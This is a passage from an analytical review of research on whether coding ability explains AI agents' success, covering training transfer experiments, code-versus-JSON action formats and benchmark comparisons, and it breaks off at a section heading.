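Code in pretraining could also help agents without making them better programmers. An agent usually calls a tool by writing a short structured message full of brackets, quotation marks and names. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), which concerns small models, points out that these sequences are common in code and rare in prose. Code also contains many examples of correctly paired brackets and quotation marks. A model trained on a lot of code would therefore be more likely to write a valid tool call, even if it could not solve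 a harder programming problem. This proposed explanation would fit the weak agents of 2023 well, since many of them failed because of invalid formats.

### Short programs, file edits and searching a repository

A more direct test compares different kinds of coding practice for the same agent task. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding-specialised model, on records of successful attempts by stronger models, then tested it as an agent in the OpenHands harness.

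Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter version had evidently not learned to work as an agent from specialising in code. It solved only 1.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the set of repairs to real software. It edited the right file in 4.4% of cases and repeated the same action at least three times in a row in about 40% of its runs.

Xie and colleagues designed four training tasks set in repositories, the collections of files that make up software projects. Three of them require no new program code. In function search, the agent receives a description of a function, finds the function and documents it. In fault search, it finds the cause of a reported fault and writes a comment with a plan for the repair. In dependency search, it marks every part of the repository that a given function uses. Only the fourth task, function writing, asks the agent to write working code. This table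 shows the results of about 500 training examples of each kind:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified (repairs) | SWT-Bench Verified (writing tests) | Commit-0 Lite (building libraries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Complete repairs | 10.6% | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| Function search | 12.8% | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| Fault search | 9.6% | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| Dependency search | 6.4% | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| Function writing | 7.8% | 2.5% | 9.3% |

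Training on function search led to 64 successful repairs out of 500 tasks, compared with 39 for training on function writing. The same two models produced the training records for both, so a better teacher can't explain the difference. Training on function search also led to 11 more successful repairs than training on complete repairs, but that gap could easily be chance.

How agents spend their time may explain this. In successful runs on SWE-bench, 49% of actions involved exploring the repository and only 13% involved writing the solution. In Commit-0, where the agent builds a library, writing the solution made up 54% of actions, and training on function writing helped slightly more than training on function search. Coding practice may therefore matter more when more of the job is coding, but the difference was only half a percentage point.

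Training on all four tasks raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 32.4%. The share of runs with repeated actions fell from 29% to 2%, and the share of edits in the right file rose from 46% to 75%. Much of the improvement therefore involved finding the right file and not getting stuck repeating actions.

Training on complete repairs from a different dataset, SWE-Gym, raised the larger model's repair score to 20.6% but lowered its score on SWT-Bench Verified from 9.0% to 2.8%. Both benchmarks test software work, so both scores should have risen if the training had improved one general coding skill.

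### What made the training transfer

To find out which features of the training mattered, Xie and colleagues ran further experiments on 50 easier SWE-bench tasks that DeepSeek-V3 could solve. One experiment used LiveCodeBench, a set of short, stand-alone programming exercises. They put each exercise inside a dummy repository so that the agent used the same harness and tools as in a real repair.

Training on short programs transferred poorly to repairing code in repositories. It did worse than training in which the agent only wrote documentation for a function in a real repository. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if training improved agents by improving their programming, because writing short programs takes more programming than writing documentation.

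The experiment may not rule out the coding explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder had already specialised in code, so a few more exercises may not have made it a better programmer. If they didn't, the experiment didn't test the effect of better coding. A full test would also report scores on new short programming tasks before and after the training.

Small features of the training records had large effects. In function search, the agent normally writes its answer into a file. When Xie and colleagues removed the file edits and put the same plan in a final message, the trained model's success on repairs collapsed. Records from OpenAI's o3-mini also made the model worse at repairs, because o3-mini often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns, and the model learned to write reasoning without calling any tools. Joining the separate turns made the same records useful.

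More demanding training tasks also worked better. Agents trained to write documentation succeeded more often than those trained on a simple renaming task, and agents trained on function search did better still. These tasks differ in more than difficulty, so another experiment compared training on the shortest quarter of the records with training on the longest quarter. Agents trained on the longest records did much better and were less likely to submit nothing. This supports the idea that agents learn from long tasks, but each long record also contains more actions to learn from, so a fairer comparison would match the total number of actions.

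Familiarity with particular software mattered less. Training on functions from 500 repositories worked better than training on the same number of functions from seven. Training on the repositories that appear in SWE-bench gave no advantage, which suggests that the model was learning ways of working rather than facts about the projects.

The small test set limits these comparisons. If two agents each had a 30% chance of success on every task, their scores on 50 tasks would typically differ by about 9 percentage points through luck alone. The collapse without file edits is large enough to take seriously, but smaller differences may not be reliable. Easy repairs may depend less on programming skill than difficult ones.

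### Office training that improved software agents

All of Xie and colleagues' training involved software, so it can't show whether an agent would learn the same habits from other work. Researchers at Surge AI, a company that produces training data, tested this with a set of office tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) and *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describe the same training run.

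In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web research and files. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 tool calls. The model first imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. It then practised the tasks through reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on the share of requirements it met.

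The training set contained no software engineering tasks, but scores rose on software benchmarks as well as on others:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service conversations | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |
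| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs and changes to real software | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 |

The SWE-Bench Pro result contradicts the prediction that agent training without code should do little for software tasks. Neither paper gives a confidence interval for the result, but their figures allow a rough check. Ritchie and colleagues report 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the model solved only after the training. The overall scores imply a net gain of about 42 tasks out of 731, so the model must have solved about 35 others only before the training.

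If the training had made no difference, each of these 112 tasks would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and a split as uneven as 77 to 35 would occur less than once in 1,000 trials. The same figures give a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 9 points for the gain. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of tasks. However, the interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, and there was only one run.

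The smaller gain of 2.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2 is much less certain. The next version of that benchmark has 89 tasks, and if Terminal-Bench 2 has about as many, the gain would be only two or three tasks.

The office training also included command-line tasks, which share many basic operations with software repair. Its training set used some tools from Toolathlon, so the gain on that benchmark partly reflects familiarity with those tools. The model began by imitating Kimi K2.6, so it may have picked up behavior that Kimi learned in its own training, possibly from software work.

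The reward could have encouraged the model simply to try harder. An attempt that met less than half the requirements still earned 0.05 for each of its first six tool calls, and a little more for ending normally and using several different tools, up to 0.40 in total. Mehta and colleagues did not repeat the training without this part of the reward, so they can't say how much of the gain came from more persistent attempts. They note that persistence could help explain the increase from 0% to 16.5% on Toolathlon's office tasks, but is a less natural explanation for the gains in finance and shopping, where the original model already had some success.

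### How the office-trained model worked

Ritchie and colleagues propose that the training improved what they call goal-directed execution, a general skill of staying on track through a long task. It has four parts: choosing the right immediate goal, building an accurate picture of the situation, keeping to the larger goal, and checking the result. They think tasks on different subjects can exercise the same skill.

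For example, a scheduling task allowed only second-year courses. The original model correctly ruled out a first-year statistics course, but later added it while fixing an overloaded semester. In a software task, the same model wrote a parser that correctly kept the line breaks in a text. It then found an old test that required the final line break to be removed, and changed the parser to pass that test. In both tasks, the original model followed the requirement at first, then broke it while solving a smaller problem. The trained model kept to the requirement in both tasks.

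Measurements across all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks also changed:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that included a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Runs with further editing after a passed test | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Repeated information when reading files | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average number of lines added | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Average number of read-only searches | 25.6 | 23.9 |

The model searched about as often but reread less, and it tested its work much more. Testing is also a programming practice, so the increase could reflect better coding. But it is easier to explain by the office tasks, which rewarded correct final results, than by new knowledge of programming.

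The examples are weaker evidence because Ritchie and colleagues chose them from tasks that only the trained model solved. Comparing a failed attempt with a successful one will nearly always show something the successful agent did better. The roughly 35 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the model stopped solving after training would provide a useful check. If the trained model kept track of requirements and tested its work just as well on those tasks, the four habits would explain less of the improvement.

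The researchers also acknowledge that greater persistence, better instruction following or better tool use could explain part of the gain. Their experiment shows that software practice was unnecessary for this gain. But because no comparison model received an equal amount of software training, we can't conclude that office practice is as effective as software practice.

### Reinforcement learning on coding tasks

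Three of the same researchers ran an experiment with coding tasks a few months later, described in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding-specialised model with a trillion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks, without an imitation stage.

The reward for a repository task was the share of hidden tests the agent passed for the requested changes. If the agent broke anything that had worked before, it received nothing, so the reward encouraged careful work as well as programming.

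Scores rose on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
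| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Half of the intervals just include zero, but the combined evidence is stronger. The average gain was 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one test because they share most of their tasks. The original model's 31.0% on DeepSWE, a test of adding features to real software, is a published score. The model scored 26.5% in the researchers' own run, and using that score would make the gain larger and put its interval above zero.

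The improvement also carried over to Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, which used harnesses that were absent from training. SWE-Marathon tasks also require building complete systems, which takes hours, though the number of solved tasks rose only from one to five.

Mehta and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better habits of finishing and checking work. The original model's failures on DeepSWE support this, because the median failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On one task with 20 requirements, the original model built almost the whole feature but failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them where the instructions said and passed every test.

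Another task required a program to decompress files, but the environment had no compressed files to test it on. The trained model first wrote a compressor, used it to make test files, and checked that the decompressor recovered the originals. This takes considerable programming skill, so coding and checking can't always be clearly separated. The trained model also took fewer steps overall (the median on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98), so it was not simply working longer.

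Mehta and colleagues also cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who argue that much of the gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks comes from making a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find on some attempts. If that happened here, the training may have made the agent more reliable without adding much new coding ability.

All six benchmarks consist of software or command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench 3 is the most varied, with tasks in software, science, machine learning, operations, security, hardware and media. But the trained model solved only eight of its tasks, which is too few to compare seven fields. Agents also do all of the Terminal-Bench 3 tasks through a command line, where programming is useful whatever the subject. The experiment therefore does not show whether coding practice would improve an agent at customer service, web browsing or office work.

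### Coding skill or a general skill at long tasks

The general skill explains more of these results than coding skill does. It fits the gain from office training, the benefit of searching repositories without writing code, and the poor results of short programs. In a related 2026 paper cited by Ritchie and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that, across four training environments, agents did better in other fields when their training had involved richer information and longer tasks. Realism and surface similarity mattered less. Liu and colleagues deliberately varied only the richness of the information, so something else could explain the apparent benefit of longer tasks.

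Both Surge AI experiments tested models on SWE-Bench Pro. Office training raised one model's score from 20.5% to 26.3%, and coding training raised a different model's score from 60.1% to 64.8%. On the logit scale, which adjusts for the different starting points, these are gains of 0.32 and 0.20. The models and training methods differed too much to conclude that office work is better practice for software agents. But if agent ability came through coding ability, we would expect coding practice to have a clear advantage, and these figures don't show one.

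Both experiments call for some caution because Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks, has a commercial interest in the results. Such data becomes more valuable if it is found to teach broadly useful habits. The company's researchers report many of the weaknesses themselves, but an independent repetition with several training runs would provide stronger evidence than further analysis of the same two models.

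There is also a way for coding to be essential even though these experiments show little benefit from practising it. Suppose that an agent needs both coding skill and skill at long tasks, as in the non-compensatory model. These are three invented agents:

| Agent | Coding | Skill at long tasks | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good coder, poor at long tasks | 3 | −1 | 26% |
| The same agent after coding practice | 4 | −1 | 26% |
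| The same agent after practice at long tasks | 3 | 0 | 48% |

Better coding adds less than one percentage point here because the agent's coding was already good enough, while practice at long tasks adds 22 points. An agent that handled long tasks well but coded poorly would benefit from coding practice instead. A training experiment therefore measures what limits a particular model, which may differ from what the work requires.

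Kimi K2.7 Code and Qwen2.5-Coder both resemble the first agent in the table. Kimi K2.7 Code usually built most of a feature but missed a detail. Qwen2.5-Coder had specialised in code but kept repeating actions and editing the wrong files. Results from such models suggest that coding ability isn't the main limit at present, but they can't show that a model with poor coding skills would succeed. To test that, researchers would have to start with models that are weak at coding but reasonably good at long tasks.

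The comparison should also include work outside software. Researchers could give copies of one model the same amount of practice on short programs, long software tasks or long office tasks, then test every copy on software repair, customer service and office work. If both kinds of long task improved scores on all three tests and short programs improved none, a general skill would be the best explanation. If short programs improved customer service, but only in copies whose coding scores also rose, the claim that programming ability explains agents' success would have much better support than it has now.

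## Experiments on agents that act by writing code

Some harnesses let an agent act by writing short programs, which the harness then runs. An agent in such a harness has to write code even to compare prices or plan a trip. This is the most direct way coding skill could matter outside programming. Researchers can test whether acting through code helps by giving one model the same tasks and changing only the form of its actions. Writing code has often raised success rates on tasks outside software, but the gain depends on the model and on small details of the harness.

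### Two ways to find the cheapest quote

Suppose a company has 200 supplier quotes and asks an agent for the cheapest one that offers delivery within 14 days, a warranty of at least two years, and free installation. The harness has a tool, get_quote, that returns one quote.

In most harnesses, the agent calls the tool by writing a message in JSON, a text format for named values. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next action. The agent does this 200 times, then compares the quotes. It needs to write valid messages, avoid skipping a quote, and read a long record accurately, but it hardly needs to program.

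The amount of text the model reads grows quickly because it rereads the whole record at every step. If each quote is 100 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process), the quotes total only 20,000 tokens, but the model reads about 2 million.

A script can do the same work in one action:

```
quotes = [get_quote(n) for n in range(1, 201)]
suitable = [q for q in quotes if q["days"] <= 14
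            and q["warranty"] >= 2 and q["free_installation"]]
print(min(suitable, key=lambda q: q["price"]))
```

The script fetches every quote, keeps those that meet the three conditions, and prints the cheapest. The model reads only that quote and no longer has to keep track of 200 results, but it has to turn the conditions into code and know how the tool stores its data. If the prices are text, Python compares them character by character and ranks "1,050" below "980". The script would then run without an error and print the wrong quote, a mistake that an agent reading the two prices would be unlikely to make.

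Many models can also request several tool calls in one message, which saves steps. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* that this can fail when a task needs many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made all the required JSON calls in tasks that needed up to 70, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. When it wrote code instead, it made every call at both 72 and 100. GPT-5.6 Sol did not have this problem at 100 JSON calls, so the limit does not apply to all models.

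### Python actions compared with JSON and text

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced CodeAct, a method in which every action is a piece of Python code. They compared it with JSON and plain text actions in 17 models.

In one experiment, models had to make only a single tool call, so loops and other features of programming could not help. Python was the best format for eight of the 17 models. The strongest model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, did better with JSON (82.7%) than with Python (76.7%). Wang and colleagues suggest that developers of commercial models may have trained them specifically to write JSON.

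The other experiment used 82 tasks in web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing. Most of them required several calls to several tools. Python gave the highest success rate, sometimes tied with another format, for 12 of the 17 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Python | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
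| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% | 56.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 51.2% | 26.8% | 20.7% |
| Claude Instant | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% |
| Lemur 70B | 13.4% | 15.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Wang and colleagues summarise the advantage of Python as up to 20 percentage points, which is the best model's gain. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained more, 24 points over its next best format.

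The gain was generally larger for stronger models. Python beat JSON by an average of 9 points among the nine commercial models and by less than one point among the eight open ones, most of which solved almost none of the tasks in any format. But Claude Instant, which had the fourth highest score with JSON, scored 11 points lower with Python.

Extra training on code did not always make models better at acting through code. In the single-call experiment, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 wrote correct Python calls in 38.1% of cases. CodeLlama, a descendant of the same size with extra training on code, was correct in at most 14.0% of cases in any format. But Lemur, another code-trained descendant of Llama 2, wrote correct Python calls in 58.6% of cases, compared with 35.6% for Llama 2 of the same size. Lemur's developers also designed it for agents, so code training may not explain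 the whole difference. On the 82 longer tasks, Lemur's lead with Python was only about 2 percentage points. The prompts for these tasks contained no examples, and Wang and colleagues think the open models had trouble following complex instructions without them.

Part of Python's advantage may also come from a limit of 10 turns per task. An agent that makes one call at a time can run out of turns on a task that a script would finish in two. The best model needed an average of 5.5 turns with Python, 7.6 with JSON and 7.7 with text. A higher limit might have narrowed the gap in success rates, although the agents would still have needed more turns with JSON.

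### Newer models and a difference in the harness

Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison with 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026, using 309 requests from BFCL v4, a test of function calling. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON. But the average was slightly lower with code (77.0% compared with 78.6%), because three OpenAI models each scored 20 to 27 points lower with code.

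Those three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, often wrote the characters `\n` instead of starting a new line, so their longer scripts failed to run. This error is weak evidence about whether a model can solve programming problems, and a harness that repaired the line breaks might have removed most of the loss. Without these three models, the averages are 82.3% with code and 78.0% with JSON.

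The tools in this test only returned the arguments the model gave them. The test therefore measures whether models can write correct calls, but not whether their scripts can use the data that comes back. In the example with 200 quotes, most of the benefit comes from filtering the returned data.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested this part of the work with simulated tools for billing, calendars, inventory, customer records and other office functions. Three open models each attempted 119 tasks. They used JSON calls, scripts with a description of the data each tool returns, or scripts without that description:

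| Model | JSON calls | Scripts, data described | Scripts, data not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

With the descriptions, Qwen and Nemotron succeeded more often using scripts than using JSON calls, and all three models used 70% to 90% fewer tokens. Gemma's success rate rose by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance. Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron each did about 20 points worse with scripts than with JSON calls.

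A model can learn how a tool stores its data by printing one result, but this harness allowed only three script runs per task. Rai also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the problem. The losses may therefore be smaller with more runs and extended reasoning turned on.

The agents in the comparison of JSON calls and scripts also differed in how they found tools. Those that used JSON calls saw descriptions of all the tools at every step, while those that wrote scripts searched for the tools they needed. Rai also compared the two kinds of agent when a small separate model chose a few tools for both. Scripts still had higher success rates, by 16 points for Qwen, 7 for Gemma and 11 for Nemotron. Code itself therefore probably explains part of the gain, although the script agents could fall back on JSON calls if the chosen tools were insufficient.

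Rai, an independent researcher, both built the tasks and wrote the descriptions. The 119 tasks come from only 21 templates, so they are less varied than 119 separately designed tasks would be. The effect of removing the descriptions is large enough to remain detectable in a test that accounts for the shared templates, but real office systems may cause other problems.

Agents can also act by clicking and typing on a screen. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, mentions this option alongside code and tool calls but does not compare their success rates. An agent that can only use a screen would have to open the quotes one by one or find a sorting menu, so reading images accurately would matter more than programming. The experiments by Wang, Patel and Rai did not include this kind of agent, so their results apply only where software tools are available.

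### Software agents with different tools

In software work, changing an agent's tools has had less effect on its success. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 100 software repairs and a set of computation problems. Each agent worked with its usual tools, with a command line and no editing tools, or with a single tool for running code.

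Success rates under the three options differed by less than three percentage points for each agent and type of task, but costs differed more. Compared with the cheaper of the other two options, the single code tool cut the cost of computation tasks by 25% for Claude Code and the cost of repairs by 20% for Codex. It seemed to make repairs more expensive for Claude Code, which had to write a script for every edit, but that difference could be due to chance.

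This does not contradict the gains that Wang and colleagues found when they compared agents that could write programs with agents that could not. An agent with a command line can already write and run programs, so Yang and colleagues mostly took away the alternatives to code.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six sets of tools for software repair, using the same models and tasks for each. The tools were designed to offer nearly the same information and actions. One agent had only a command line, and another could only write Python. The other four each had a command line plus one addition: simple tools for searching and editing files, a search tool that accepts ordinary language, a place to record hypotheses, or a place to write notes.

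Three models attempted 65 repairs ten times with each set of tools, for a total of 11,700 runs. Each model's success rate was broadly similar across the six sets, but its behaviour changed. The table shows the average number of steps and an estimate of how often nine attempts at the same repair would all succeed:

| Model | Steps, command line | Steps, Python | All nine succeed, command line | All nine succeed, simple tools added | All nine succeed, Python |
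|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 77 | 46 | 2.0% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 47 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 55 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 25.2% |

Python saved steps because the agents could combine several operations in one script, not because it gave them new abilities. Xu and colleagues sampled 100 Python actions and found that 97 did something the command-line agents could also do.

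The simple tools made all three models more consistent, and helped Qwen3-Coder most. With only a command line, it averaged 3.1 errors per run in commands, edits and file locations, compared with about half an error for the other two models. The simple tools cut its faulty edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. So even a coding-specialised model can benefit from tools that reduce how much code it has to write.

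The language-based search tool led all three models to read more of the relevant files, but also more irrelevant ones. The places for hypotheses and notes had little effect, because the models mostly used them to record what they would have written anyway.

### Did training work by making the agent use code more?

If writing code helps agents, training might improve them simply by teaching them to write code more often. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reinforcement learning. The experiment started from mathematical problems with known solutions, such as deciding how much stock to order. A language model turned each problem into a realistic scenario with tools for gathering information and making decisions. The agent could also run Python.

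Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on inventory, delivery routing and negotiation problems. They tested it on new problems of these and other kinds, with scores from 0 for a simple default strategy to 1 for the best possible result. These are the averages for five kinds of problem, presented in three ways:

| Presentation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete written problem, one answer | 0.962 | 0.992 |
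| All numbers given, decisions made step by step | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Numbers found through tools, decisions made step by step | 0.204 | 0.815 |

Before training, the model could solve the written problems with Python's help, but it did badly when it had to act on the same numbers over many steps. One task was to stock a shelf for seven periods with a single budget for all of them. The original and trained models both looked up all eight products and ran code. The original model planned each period separately, spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods, and scored 0. The trained model planned all seven periods together and scored 1.

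Training also made the model use code more. The share of episodes (attempts at a task) with code rose from 50.4% to 79.2% across 11 kinds of problem. To estimate how much this contributed to the higher scores, Shen and colleagues used a method called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. An invented agent shows how it works:

| | Episodes with code | Success with code | Success without code | Overall success |
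|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| After training | 80% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Suppose the agent had used code in 80% of episodes but had become no better at episodes with or without code. Its overall success rate would have been 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.36. Using code more often therefore accounts for 0.06 of the total gain of 0.20. The other 0.14 comes from better results within each kind of episode.

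The split depends partly on the order of the calculation. If we change the success rates first and the share of episodes second, more frequent use of code accounts for 0.075 and better results for 0.125.

In the real experiment, eight kinds of problem had enough variation in code use for this calculation. The average score rose by 0.443, and greater use of code accounted for only 0.030 of that, or about 7%. For delivery routing, the contribution of greater code use was negative, because the original model had scored lower in episodes with code (0.051) than it had overall (0.148).

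The decomposition does not show what caused the gain. Agents choose when to write code, and the invented agent may have done so mainly on easy tasks. The gap between 0.40 and 0.20 would then reflect task difficulty, and making the agent write more code might not help.

Skills other than coding can't account for all of the remaining 93% either, because better code also improves results within episodes that use code. The trained model's plan for all seven periods required both a better program and better planning. The high scores on written problems suggest that programming was not the main weakness, but they were so close to 1 that an improvement would have been hard to detect.

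A clearer test would run both versions of the model on the same tasks, with and without Python. If the trained model kept most of its advantage without Python, better or more frequent coding could explain only a small part of the gain. The experiment would also need several training runs, since Shen and colleagues had only one.

### Coding as a requirement of the harness

An agent's dependence on coding ability may come partly from its harness. In Rai's experiment, Qwen and Gemma had similar success rates with JSON calls, at 85.7% and 86.6%. When they wrote scripts without a description of the returned data, Qwen was 31 points ahead. A researcher who used only these scripts might conclude that office work depends heavily on coding ability, but would see almost no difference between the models with JSON calls.

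The same problem could affect factor studies. If a benchmark's organisers replaced JSON calls with scripts, its scores might correlate more closely with scores on programming tests, even with the same tasks and models. *Agent psychometrics* adds one ability for the model and another for the harness, which would not capture this effect, because the change of harness helped Qwen and hurt Gemma.

A developer whose agent does badly with scripts therefore has options besides training it on code. Describing the data that each tool returns raised Gemma's success with scripts by 23 points without any training.

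## Coding models and coding agents on work outside software

In published scores, strong coding models are usually among the better agents outside software, but their coding scores don't reliably predict how well they will do there. The connection is looser than we would expect if coding skill were the main route to agent success. In that case, a model with extra training on software should also beat the general-purpose model from the same family at office tasks, web research and other agent work. Coding agents in business systems also fail in ways that have little to do with whether their code runs.

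### GPT-5.2 and its coding sibling

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 as a general model and GPT-5.2-Codex as a version for software work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) lists scores for both at the same reasoning setting:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs and changes to real software | 55.6% | 56.4% | +0.8 |
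| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 62.2% | 64.0% | +1.8 |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond | Freelance programming | 74.6% | 76.0% | +1.4 |
| Capture the Flag | Computer security puzzles | 67.7% | 67.4% | −0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop computer tasks | 37.9% | 38.2% | +0.3 |

The comparison can't distinguish complete transfer of coding skill from none, because the coding model leads by less than two points even on the software tests. It leads by 0.3 points on the desktop test. Its average gain on the first three tests is 0.06 on the logit scale, which would be about 1.5 points on OSWorld-Verified. On a test of 400 tasks, roughly OSWorld's size, a score near 38% typically varies by 2.4 points through luck. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't include how the two models' training differed, and some of the difference may have nothing to do with code.

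The next release, GPT-5.3-Codex, has no general-purpose counterpart, because OpenAI designed it to combine the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. It scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 15 points higher than GPT-5.2. On GDPval, which compares models' presentations, spreadsheets and other work products with those of professionals in 44 occupations, each model matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons.

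GPT-5.3-Codex had improved at command-line work but not at professional work, and the next release, GPT-5.4, did the opposite. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval, 12 points more than GPT-5.3-Codex. Its Terminal-Bench score was two points lower, at 75.1%, and its SWE-Bench Pro score was one point higher. OpenAI had put particular effort into spreadsheets, presentations and documents.

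Scores on other tests outside software changed by very different amounts between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The newer model gained 27 points on OSWorld-Verified and 11 on BrowseComp, which tests searching the web for hard-to-find facts. It also gained 11 points on OpenAI's internal test of financial models for investment banking, but lost 5 on FinanceAgent. A change in coding ability alone would not easily explain why the score rose on one finance test and fell on the other.

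Better vision could account for part of the gain on desktop tasks. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex screenshots at their original resolution, its score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 64.7% to 74.0%.

These are OpenAI's own results, and the reasoning settings for GDPval differed between models. Developers' priorities could also be a common cause, since each release reflects many training decisions. Still, GDPval and Terminal-Bench scores moved separately, which counts against the strong form of the mediation claim.

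### A coding agent in a business system

Companies usually keep their order, stock and staff records in software that accepts commands from other programs, so a coding agent could in principle do much of a company's office work by writing scripts. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested this in Odoo, a system that businesses use to manage sales, purchasing, manufacturing and staff.

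They built a fictional company in Odoo, with products, vendors, prices and delivery times. The agent could use only bash, which runs commands and scripts. It had login details for the database and basic examples of five kinds of record, but no full manual, so it had to explore the system through code, decide what the company should do, and write more code to carry it out.

One task involves two customers who want office chairs. The first needs 40 within 7 days and has $12,000, and the second needs 30 within 10 days and has $9,000. The company must keep a gross margin of at least 25%, keep its purchasing costs low and leave its list prices unchanged. Both budgets come to $300 a chair, so each chair can cost the company at most $225. The agent also has to divide the existing stock between the customers, decide how many chairs to build, and order any missing parts in time.

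Ivanov and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both at their highest reasoning settings, on 20 scenarios of rising difficulty. A separate program then compared the database with the correct result. It checked whether the agent had met the constraints, found the best solution, followed the company's policies and linked related records, such as a purchase order and the sale it was for.

In a first trial, Claude reliably scored above 80% on 10 easy scenarios, which involved jobs such as creating an order, choosing the cheapest vendor or issuing an invoice. As the number of constraints grew, the agent's solutions first became more expensive than necessary and then stopped meeting the constraints. Some of the harder scenarios required at least five decisions under at least five constraints, which people found hard to solve without a computer.

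GPT-5's business plans were at least as good as Claude's, but it made more mistakes in the API requests its scripts sent to Odoo. These mistakes lowered its scores on all four checks. Coding skill can therefore limit a business agent, at least in a harness where code is the only way to act. GPT-5 might have matched Claude if it had been given ready-made tools for orders and invoices, just as Gemma matched Qwen in Rai's experiment when both used JSON calls.

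### Mistakes that cause no error message

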